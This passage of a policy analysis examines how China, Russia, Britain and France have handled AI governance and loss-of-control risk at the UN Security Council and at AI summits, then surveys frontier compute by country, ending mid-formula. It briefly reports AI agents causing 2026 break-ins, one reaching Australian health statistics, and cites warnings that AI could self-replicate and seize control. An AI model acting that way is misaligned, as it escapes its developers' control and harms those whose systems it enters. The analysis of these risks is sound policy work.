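China also leads a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at the UN. Fudan University reports that more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations attended the group's meeting in May 2026, where the UN's technology envoy spoke. In his address, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) said the group exists because global governance of AI has to keep pace with the times.

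China has put less effort into the Council. It held the presidency in November 2023 and February 2025 but called no formal meeting on AI in either month. Attending other countries' meetings gives China a chance to criticise American export controls in front of the United States and ten elected members, most of which also depend on foreign technology.

### The governance initiative and the organisation in Shanghai

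Ma and Fu both draw on the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping announced it in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Fu (2025) summarised it for the Group of Friends in *Opening Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, saying that all should discuss AI governance, promote it and share the benefits.

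The initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It proposes testing systems according to their level of risk and says that AI must always remain under human control. It also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. This put China's stated position close to that of António Guterres, who had welcomed the idea of a UN agency for AI three months earlier.

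China then started an institution of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and Ma mentioned the proposal to the Council that September. A year later Fu announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization now existed in Shanghai. He called it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI and invited more countries to join.

The organisation is not part of the UN, which is awkward given the demand that the UN be the main channel. China can answer that any country may join, whereas the United States chose the members of Pax Silica. That distinction is fair, but the host of an organisation usually has more influence over its staff and agenda than other members do.

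The Shanghai organisation matters to the Council mostly as an alternative to it. China has presented the organisation as a way to share technology and coordinate rules and standards, not as an inspectorate. If it succeeds, China will have less need for a Council committee on AI, where the United States would have a veto. It could also help developing countries agree on common positions that Council members would later have to take into account. But it can bind only the states that join, and the United States is unlikely to, so states would still need the Council to bind those that stay out.

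### How far China names loss of control

China's statements in the Council refer to control of AI in different ways, and the remedies they name have become no more precise.

| Statement | On dangers and control | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Zhang Jun | Risks beyond human control must not occur; people must be able to pause AI at critical moments | Early warning and response systems; testing throughout a system's life; clear responsibility within leading companies |
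| September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu | AI must remain under human control; its misuse by armed forces may lead to disasters | Ethical norms; accountability rules; standards that states agree on |
| September 2026, Fu Cong | AI brings "endogenous and derivative" risks; people must keep the final decision in military uses | Better regulation; emergency response; cooperation across borders |
| November 2026, Fu Cong | AI could drive the escalation of conflicts | A fair system of global technology governance, with the UN as main channel |

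Zhang's speech remains the clearest. It came close to describing loss of control when it mentioned a pause button, which is only useful for a system that may do something its operators do not want. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the speech in its entry *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council Briefing* (2023) as applying mainly to governments and not to the private sector, although Zhang also told leading companies to avoid technologies with serious harmful consequences.

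Fu's "endogenous" risks are those that arise within the technology itself, not from its use. The vocabulary comes from Chinese policy documents, some of which are much more explicit. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee warned in its AI safety framework that future systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. Chinese officials have therefore endorsed a version of the loss-of-control argument at home, but in the Council they use broader phrases that also cover software faults.

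Neither Xinhua nor Jiemian News reports that Fu mentioned the break-ins of summer 2026, which is surprising, since American models had caused them. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit that week, and the two governments were working on their arrangement for AI incidents, so Fu may have wanted to avoid embarrassing his hosts. China also has leading laboratories, and any of them could have a similar accident.

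None of these statements explains who would decide to pause a system, what evidence would justify a pause, or how other countries would know it had happened. All four September briefers were more specific. The closest match is between their proposals for incident reporting and Fu's request for emergency response and cooperation across borders. China could accept a notification system without contradicting its past statements.

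China would also have to change little under rules that made each government responsible for regulating its own developers, because its regulators already require companies to assess the security of public chatbots and register them before release. Letting foreigners check whether a Chinese laboratory could stop its agents would be a much larger concession, and China has not offered it in the Council.

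### Russia: the wrong forum

Russia's first statement, in July 2023, was more about jurisdiction than AI. Dmitry Polyanskiy, its deputy ambassador, thought the nature of any threat to peace was still unclear. He wanted experts to discuss this first in specialised bodies, for several years if necessary. He also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

The Russian representative gave a fuller argument in September 2025, according to the United Nations transcript. He said he found it hard to see how the general topic of AI fitted the Council's mandate to maintain peace and security. He also said that Western states were overrepresented in the Council and might impose a self-serving approach there to protect their technological lead. Russia's mission repeated this second objection around the September 2026 meeting, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности*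 (2026) from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

Russia is right that NATO's members were overrepresented, since they held six of the fifteen seats at both meetings but make up only about a sixth of the UN. But six votes cannot pass a resolution, and Russia has a veto to protect itself, as the United States does. Like the American objection, Russia's makes more sense as a worry that repeated debates will create expectations.

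The objection about the mandate is more serious, at least for AI in general. It fails for the narrower dangers France described, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, because resolution 1540 already covers biological weapons and Russia voted for it.

Russia preferred to address cyberattacks that involve AI in the UN's new permanent mechanism on information security, and military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission and the group of government experts on autonomous weapons. All states can take part in these forums on equal terms, which is an advantage over the Council. But the forums are slow, and a single objector can block the expert group because it works by consensus. None of them is responsible for dealing with a civilian general-purpose AI system that escapes its developer's control.

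Yet the same speech contained the strongest warning about AI that any permanent member gave that day. The representative said that nobody fully understood the risks and that the race to outpace rivals in AI, which he compared to the arms race, could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Minutes earlier, Michael Kratsios had dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation. Russia used the warning to criticise countries that expand a poorly understood technology without making it safe for everyone. It did not propose slowing the race, in which it is not among the leaders.

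### Controls for each state to set

Alexander Repkin, another deputy ambassador, spoke for Russia in September 2026. Shang and Tan report that he said reducing the risks of AI meant first of all ensuring human control over how it works. He added that states should decide on those controls at national level, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

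National controls are a sensible starting point, since only a government can compel the companies on its territory, but they are not enough for loss of control. Even the strictest Australian AI law might not have kept an OpenAI agent out of the country's health statistics, because the agent's developer was in California. If each state alone decides what its developers must do, other states have no agreed standard to cite when those developers' systems cause harm abroad.

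Repkin used "intergovernmental" to mean that governments, not companies, should conduct the dialogue. Three of that day's four briefers were company executives. There is a good case for keeping companies from negotiating the rules that will apply to them, but they hold most of the evidence about how their models behave, so governments that talked only to one another would know less about the problem.

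Russia also opposes a monopoly on AI. Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, told the state news agency Sputnik in July 2026 that AI should serve all countries and not "a narrow circle of states and corporations" (*Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI*, 2026). In October, after the United States had begun to call AI "super intelligence", he told Sputnik that the new name was part of an American strategy of technological dominance (*Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

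In November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The draft has thirteen points and excludes military uses. In Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), Dmitry Chumakov, a deputy ambassador, says that AI must not become the privilege of a few states or companies, and that Russia will keep promoting the text until the full Assembly considers it in December.

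Russia's draft passed with 79 votes because abstentions do not count in the Assembly, but 99 countries opposed it or declined to back it. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 had passed without a vote. According to Kommersant, the Russian draft says that states must respect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American resolution contains almost the same sentence, so many governments probably objected to the sponsor as well as to the text.

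### Different stakes, different ambitions

China and Russia share many positions, though they are not a single bloc. Both put state authority first, and both welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. Neither voted against the Panel's members in February 2026. Both complain about exclusive Western groups, though China has been a guest in some of them and attended the Bletchley summit. Russia criticises the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as closed to most of the world.

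But China and Russia often vote differently. In September 2024, just before the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, Russia tried to add a paragraph saying that the UN must not intervene in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment, with China abstaining. China and Russia split again that December over the Assembly's resolution on military AI.

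China and Russia also have different stakes in AI rules. Chinese companies are among the leading developers, so serious rules on frontier AI would apply to them, which gives China a strong interest in helping to write those rules. It also wants recognition as an author of the global system, and has an initiative, a group of supporters and now an organisation for that purpose. Russia has no comparable AI industry, so a rule on frontier models would put few duties on its companies, but Russia would also have little part in designing the tests or technical standards. Its influence comes mainly from procedure, which may be why it cares so much about which forum discusses AI and whether decisions there need its consent.

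These differences affect what each would want in return for agreeing. China might want easier access to chips, or at least a text that criticised technological barriers, and the United States would resist both. Russia would be more likely to ask for wording that left all controls to national governments. Such wording would be easier to write, but it could remove most of the value of a resolution on loss of control.

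### Principle or tactics

The best evidence that China and Russia mean what they say is their consistency, since they held their views on state authority long before frontier AI. Russia has proposed UN discussions of information security since 1998, and in 2011 the two countries jointly proposed a code of conduct that stressed each state's rights over its own information space. Russia has also resisted other extensions of the Council's agenda, which is partly why it vetoed the 2021 draft resolution on climate change. China also applies its belief in state control at home, where it regulates AI companies closely.

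But consistency is weak evidence of principle when the principle also serves a state's interests. Opposition to export controls helps Chinese companies buy chips. Support for open-source AI, which Fu also expressed in September 2026, helps the Chinese companies that publish their models. Russia gives up nothing by objecting to Western forums, because the organisers do not usually invite it.

Cases in which following the principle would have worked against the state's own interests are more informative. China told the Council not to overstretch national security, but in 2025 it cited national security when it restricted exports of rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. Russia told the Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus. Two months later it pushed its own resolution through a committee, although 57 countries voted against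 it. A defender could say that the September statement was about dialogue and that voting is normal in the Assembly. Still, Russia did without consensus where it could win, after insisting on it where it was in the minority.

The tactical reading is therefore stronger for Russia. The evidence on China is more mixed, because China has spent money and diplomatic effort on AI capacity-building and has supported UN bodies whose reports it does not control. Wong and Fedasiuk see a diplomatic offensive against American leadership, and challenging that leadership is probably one of China's aims. But its concern about losing control of AI may still be sincere, since a government so attached to control has its own reasons to fear a system that nobody can stop. China has not yet told the Council what outside checks it would accept on its own laboratories.

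## Britain and France: the Council and the AI summits

Britain and France ask for the outside checks on AI developers that China has not offered and the United States resists. Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023 and hosted the Bletchley Park AI summit that November. France hosted an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 and called the Council's meeting on loss of control in September 2026. Neither appears to have put a draft resolution on frontier AI to the Council, although any member may propose one.

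### Britain in 2023: principles for the Council, testing for the summit

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired the July 2023 meeting. He said AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life", as ThePrint reported. He wanted AI to be open (supporting freedom and democracy), responsible (consistent with human rights and the rule of law), secure (safe and predictable by design) and resilient (trusted by the public, with critical systems protected). He also warned that AI could help states and other groups pursue weapons of mass destruction.

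Few governments would object to those four principles, and accepting them committed nobody to anything. Cleverly's most concrete announcement in the speech was that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn, outside the Council.

Britain went further at the Bletchley summit than it had at the Council, where its concept note listed only forms of misuse. In the summit's declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that frontier AI might do catastrophic harm, either because people misused it or because they failed to control it. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release. Britain also set up its own institute to do such testing.

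Britain had good reasons to do the detailed work at the summit, where it could choose the guests, include companies alongside governments, and leave out Russia, which had just questioned in the Council whether AI belonged on the agenda.

RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, says Britain wanted the summits that began at Bletchley to improve the science on frontier risk, give companies a place to present and improve their safety plans, and encourage cooperation across geopolitical divides. The first aim led to the International AI Safety Report. The second made progress in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The third depended on the United States and China continuing to attend and to sign.

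France's statement in July 2023 was more about conflict than frontier models. France presented AI as a potential tool for peacekeepers and, like most members, raised the issue of disinformation.

After Bletchley, Britain's statements in the Council became milder. At the informal meeting of December 2023, Woodifield, in *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, recalled the members' shared concern about disinformation and welcomed more discussion of it. Britain's ambassador, Woodward, agreed in 2024 that the Council "must remain ahead of emerging threats".

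That December her deputy, Kariuki, covered the risks in one sentence, saying that AI could escalate conflicts and cause harm. He spent most of his speech on benefits such as early warning and better emergency planning. Britain was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN's peace operations department and had given £58 million to AI research laboratories in six African countries. He cited the "UK-initiated AI Summit series" as an example of progress but did not tell the Council what the summits had concluded about catastrophic risk.

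### Paris changes the subject

France hosted the next full summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion investment fund for Europe. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers relegated the International AI Safety Report to a back room, while researchers and companies presented their work on security threats in hotels around the city. From the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

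France had a case for widening the subject, because Bletchley had dealt with the worries of the few countries that build frontier models, and many others cared more about access to AI and its energy use. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, more than twice as many as signed at Bletchley. But Ó hÉigeartaigh found the discussion of AI's current harms muted too. Investment had displaced both these harms and the more distant dangers.

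The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted before the summit that the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. Commentators mostly attributed the final American refusal to wording on diversity and inclusion.

Britain said the Paris statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with harder questions of national security. The governance complaint is not very convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain wrote, also contained little practical detail. The security complaint is stronger, because Britain had started the summit series to deal with dangerous capabilities and the Paris statement barely discussed them. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI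 Security Institute. The new name was consistent with Britain's explanation, and it also suited the Trump administration, which disliked talk of safety.

Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington, but the prime minister's office denied it. Britain would have refused to sign whether it wanted a stronger text or wanted to please Trump, so the refusal alone does not show its motive. In November 2026 Britain signed a French text that the United States did not, which counts against the suspicion, though a different prime minister was in office by then.

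### Superintelligence in the Council, 2025

France held the Council's presidency in April 2025, two months after its summit. It could have called a formal meeting on AI, but instead joined Greece and South Korea in organising the informal meeting on AI in the military domain. That subject was closer to one part of the Paris summit, where more than twenty countries had endorsed a declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons. At South Korea's open debate in September, France supported a role for the Council, and it signed the joint statement that four members published at the end of the year. Throughout, it treated AI as a tool of armies and propagandists.

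In September David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, spoke for Britain and told the Council that "superintelligence is on the horizon, able to operate, coordinate, and act on our behalf" (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). No British representative had made so strong a claim about AI in the Council before. He warned that AI could put new chemical and biological weapons within reach of malign actors, and also of disinformation, miscalculation and unintended escalation. He added that, on current trends, AI could increase the world's electricity use by as much as Japan consumes.

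Lammy's speech left out what would happen if a superintelligence did not act on our behalf, the danger Bengio had described to the Council earlier in the meeting. His answer was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. Resilience is a sensible policy for disinformation or a cyberattack, which a society can survive and recover from, but it is much less useful against a system that nobody can switch off.

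Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had already been blunter outside the Council. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that governments must avoid it "at all costs". British ministers evidently accepted the argument about loss of control, but in New York they had so far spoken only mildly about the remedy, despite describing the technology in dramatic terms.

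### 2026: both countries return to loss of control

In July 2026, before most of that summer's break-ins were public, Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, warned that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026) quotes from her essay for Chatham House, a London think tank, in which she argued that countries had agreed on nuclear weapons only after seeing what one did to Hiroshima, and could not afford to wait for the AI equivalent. She wanted the United States and China to help write the rules.

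Her history is slightly too hopeful. The first American plan for international control of atomic energy failed within about a year of Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bomb. Hiroshima gave governments a motive to agree on controls but did not make them trust each other, and distrust is also the main obstacle to rules on AI.

By September Ed Miliband, the fifth foreign secretary since Britain first raised AI in the Council, had replaced her. Shang and Tan report that he told the September meeting that governments must ensure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must get better at preventing accidents. He said people would get the full benefits of AI only once proper regulation was in place. Five days later, in *Ed Miliband addresses party conference for first time as Foreign Secretary* (Miliband, 2026), he included AI among his foreign policy priorities,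 with Ukraine, climate change and closer ties to the European Union. Miliband was less excited about the technology in his speech than Lammy had been in his, and more specific about who had to act.

The change in France was greater. Jean-Noël Barrot was already foreign minister during the Paris summit, where speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Nineteen months later he chaired a Council meeting on losing control of AI. According to Shang and Tan, he said that developers must not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN, strengthen supervision and establish a global mechanism for governing AI. France's legal case for involving the Council rested mainly on misuse. In November France's ambassador spoke again, but about a wider range of dangers.

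Barrot later wrote that the accidents happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to make their models more secure. Both companies had made such promises in Seoul. He says he called in the executives because France had incomplete knowledge of such incidents. He wanted the people who had the information to answer for it in front of governments. He also calls Hugging Face, the main victim, a "Franco-American" platform, so France had a national grievance as well as a general one.

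On 9 November, seven weeks after the Council meeting, Macron held another gathering in Paris. About fifty people took part, many by video. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which named loss of control among the risks to manage and cited the Council meeting as part of its groundwork. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan. The four people who had briefed the Council in September all came from organisations that endorsed the Call: OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Bengio's research group, LawZero.

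Developers who signed promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. They also promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation where this is "appropriate and proportionate". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories recognised the value of sharing information about incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they did not agree to create one.

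The published versions differ on one important word, "verification". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it in the list of what governments and companies urgently need to achieve. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same sentence without it. Canada's version also names only six governments, not including Britain, so Britain probably signed a little later than the first group.

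Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was too weak. It sets no common limit on how much risk a developer may take. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted in 2025 that a process confined to frontier security would attract the United States more easily than a broad one. Bessent's participation slightly supports that prediction, but the lack of an American signature suggests that a narrow subject is not enough to get the United States to sign.

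### Standing or authority

| Occasion | What the host sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Council, July 2023 (Britain) | Attention to AI's effects on peace; four general principles | No agreed text |
| Bletchley, November 2023 (Britain) | Agreement that catastrophic risk exists; testing by governments | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; testing deal with companies |
| Paris, February 2025 (France) | Investment, wider access, sustainability | Statement by about 60 countries, without Britain or the United States |
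| Council, September 2026 (France) | Rules within the UN; control that keeps pace with capability | No agreed text |
| Paris, November 2026 (France) | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | Declaration by nine governments and several companies, without the United States or China |

Both countries got texts from the gatherings they hosted and none from the Council. So why use the Council at all?

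One explanation is that middle powers use it to keep their standing. Britain and France owe their permanent seats to the outcome of the Second World War, and governments drafting the Charter today would probably not give either of them one ahead of India. They therefore gain from showing that they put the seats to good use. Their speeches offer some evidence for this explanation. Kariuki and Lammy both reminded the Council that Britain had been the first to bring AI there. Kariuki added that British scientists had won that year's two Nobel prizes for AI, and Lammy said that Britain's institute had more dedicated researchers than any other. Barrot mentioned France's permanent membership when he explained why it had acted.

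But diplomats from every country boast, and South Korea, which has no permanent seat, behaved in much the same way. It hosted the Seoul summit in 2024 and called a Council debate on AI in 2025. A desire for international standing may well have motivated all three countries, but a wish to defend a permanent seat cannot explain South Korea's actions. Britain and France also did not take every chance to be seen leading. Britain presided over the Council in November 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit, and called no formal meeting on AI.

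The other explanation is that summits lack authority. The best evidence is the 2025 Paris summit, where a new host dropped the previous agenda, two important guests would not sign, and nobody could do anything about either. Barrot's complaint about broken promises also supports this explanation, since voluntary promises were the main thing the summits had obtained from companies.

If France had wanted the Council to bind states, however, it would have needed to offer a text for the members to negotiate. Britain proposed no measures at all in 2023. Both governments knew that a veto was likely, which may be why neither tried to get binding measures. Within two months, France went back to voluntary promises from some of the same companies whose earlier promises had disappointed Barrot, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that only the Council's authority would be enough.

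The Council gave France the presence of all the great powers. At the Paris summit, the United States could refuse to sign and go home, and Russia did not normally attend the summits. In September 2026 the United States, China and Russia each had to say in public what they thought of France's proposals, and they could not choose a friendlier chairman. The presence of company heads was a smaller gain, since they attend summits too. This limited authority explains France's use of the Council in 2026 better than standing does, while standing explains more of Britain's in 2023. Britain already had a summit planned at which it meant to do the serious negotiating.

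Neither explanation accounts well for the timing. Both governments raised AI when they happened to be chairing a useful forum and their leaders were already interested in the subject. The same is true of Britain's latest plan.

### Why Britain is now using the G20

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of senior members of Parliament that humans must always retain control over AI systems. After conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of laboratories, he thought that AI might soon be developing further AI with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027, and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The plan has four guardrails:

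1. AI does what people want, and they can detect failures and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would do harm with it.

Any country could make the second and third law fairly soon, and they match what the Council's briefers requested in September. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first, so, like Bengio's proof of safety, it would halt work on the most advanced models if taken literally. Burnham did not ask for a halt, so the compact will need to specify how much evidence of control is enough.

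He is also offering other countries the institute's help in testing models, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain had wanted to lead the work on standards for some time. *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (Otago Daily Times) reported the prime minister's offer in September, the same week OpenAI asked Washington to lead instead. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham had already told the participants in Macron's November gathering that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda.

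The simplest reason for choosing the G20 is that it is Britain's turn to hold the presidency. A G20 presidency also lasts a year, with officials and ministers meeting throughout, whereas a Council presidency lasts a month. The extra time matters for technical standards, which take many rounds of drafting.

The G20's membership also suits the purpose, because it includes all five permanent members of the Council, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, the European Union, the African Union and others. The Paris Call had neither the United States nor China. Russia's complaint that Western states dominate the Council would carry less weight in the G20, where large developing countries have more of the seats.

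The Trump administration may also find a G20 compact easier to accept, because it objects above all to governance by the UN, and the G20 is not a UN body. Finance ministers do much of the G20's work, so Britain would often deal with Bessent, who joined the Paris discussion, and less with Michael Kratsios. But Trump has also attacked international oversight outside the UN, and he might reject a compact with independent checks on American companies.

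The G20 has no formal veto, but it normally works by consensus, so one determined member can block a text or strip out its substance. However, in November 2025 most members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States had boycotted the summit and objected to the text. A British compact could also go ahead without the United States, but it would then have the same gap as the Paris Call, since most of the leading laboratories are American.

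Britain is also giving up the power to bind all UN members, which only the Council has. G20 agreements don't bind even the governments that sign them, and most countries have no seat of their own in the G20, including Norway, Finland and Sierra Leone, which all signed the Paris Call.

Britain could still use the two venues together. If the rotation keeps to its usual fifteen months, Britain will preside over the Council again around May 2027, in the middle of its G20 year. It could then ask the Council to endorse any part of the compact that Washington and Beijing had already accepted, such as incident reporting. Burnham's announcement does not mention the Council.

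## Which permanent members have frontier AI

Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United States and China have developers at or near the frontier of AI. Britain is good at testing models, France has one notable developer some way behind the frontier, and Russia has very little AI capability. Britain's turn to the G20 would bring in several countries that make AI chips but have no permanent seat on the Council.

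### Models, chips and data centres

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, ranks models with an index of their capabilities. The United States has produced every model that has led the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, gives a figure of six to nine months.

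The United Nations University wrote in a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the gap between American and Chinese models had "essentially closed". Both descriptions may be fair, since a test that most good models pass will show little difference between those models. The disagreement hardly matters for preventing a catastrophe, because even on Epoch AI's figures, a dangerous capability that appeared first in an American laboratory would probably reach a Chinese one within about a year. Rules that left out either country would therefore not protect anyone for long.

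Computing power is distributed much less evenly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News, a Taiwanese site. The site also reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but relies more on less powerful ones. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the European Union's share of computing power at less than 5 per cent and the combined share of all remaining countries at about 5 per cent. Britain and Russia therefore share that 5 per cent with India, Japan, the Gulf states and all other countries.

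The largest data centres are all in the United States, as are the five largest planned sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene at 824. These estimates can easily be wrong by a third, so the order of the top three is uncertain. A large Chinese site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), so an error of that size would still leave all three American sites far larger. Colossus 2 has less than six times the Chinese site's power but about fourteen times its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do much less computation per watt.

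### What each of the five has

The American position depends on a handful of companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. Even SpaceX's laboratory had more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's site.

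China's strengths are its researchers and open models. More than half of the people behind the breakthrough by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis cited by TIME. Its weaknesses are money and chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

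Britain has a claim to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI credits the company's Gemini models to both Britain and the United States. British law applies to DeepMind's London staff and offices, but Google, which has owned the company since 2014, could move the work if that law became too strict. Britain's more secure asset is its AI Security Institute, which has over a hundred technical experts, according to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Narayan compared the institute's task to that of Britain's first four factory inspectors, appointed in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The institute is in a weaker position than those inspectors, who could enter mills by right, because it has mostly relied on companies agreeing to let it test their models.

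France has Mistral, an AI developer based in Paris. In May 2025 its Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored 147, and DeepSeek's R1, released that January, scored 139. That put France behind the United States and China, though ahead of nearly everyone else. France also has plenty of nuclear electricity for data centres, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that France, Germany and Japan, which used to lead in supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI computing.

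Russia's best-known models come from Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, an internet company, and neither competes at the frontier. American export controls keep Russia from buying advanced chips openly. It can still download open models built elsewhere, and a government with experienced hackers can do damage without the world's best model. Russia therefore has more of a stake in rules on misuse than in rules on how laboratories train models.

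### The countries that supply the chips

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals.

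South Korea matters because two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. A shortage of this memory limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, Epoch AI calculates that its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

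None of these four has a permanent seat, and Taiwan is not a UN member. The People's Republic of China, which claims the island, holds China's seat. The Council could hardly negotiate with Taiwan about chips, and any text that treated Taiwan as a separate party would invite a Chinese veto.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to host data centres and can offer cheap energy and capital. Their position is less secure than it looked a year ago. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction in the two countries and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. India has no frontier laboratory, but it has a huge number of users and software engineers, and it hosted the February 2026 AI summit.

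American strategists mainly see such countries as prizes in a contest with China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wanted technology partnerships to draw "swing states" closer to the United States and reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. That may be sensible advice for winning a race, but a limit on frontier AI would need the same countries to cooperate with both the United States and China.

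### What only the companies know

Nearly all the figures above are estimates by outsiders, who work from satellite images, customs records and financial filings. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its total computing capacity over time. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind has between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Most governments can't know much more than that, and they know even less about what a model can do while it is being trained. These gaps are the reason for France's invitation to company chiefs in September.

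Cloud companies also know something about frontier training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from these companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A cloud company can see that a customer has occupied a hundred thousand chips for three months, even if it cannot see what the customer is making. A US regulator could therefore learn of most very large training runs by questioning a few firms, but the other four permanent members would benefit only if Washington shared the answers.

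### Who would have to consent to a training cap

Suppose governments wanted to forbid, for two years, any training run of more than 10^27 calculations. That is about twice Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. To see who could break the cap, we can work out how long a given data centre would need to reach it:

days = C ÷ (N × s × u × 86,400)

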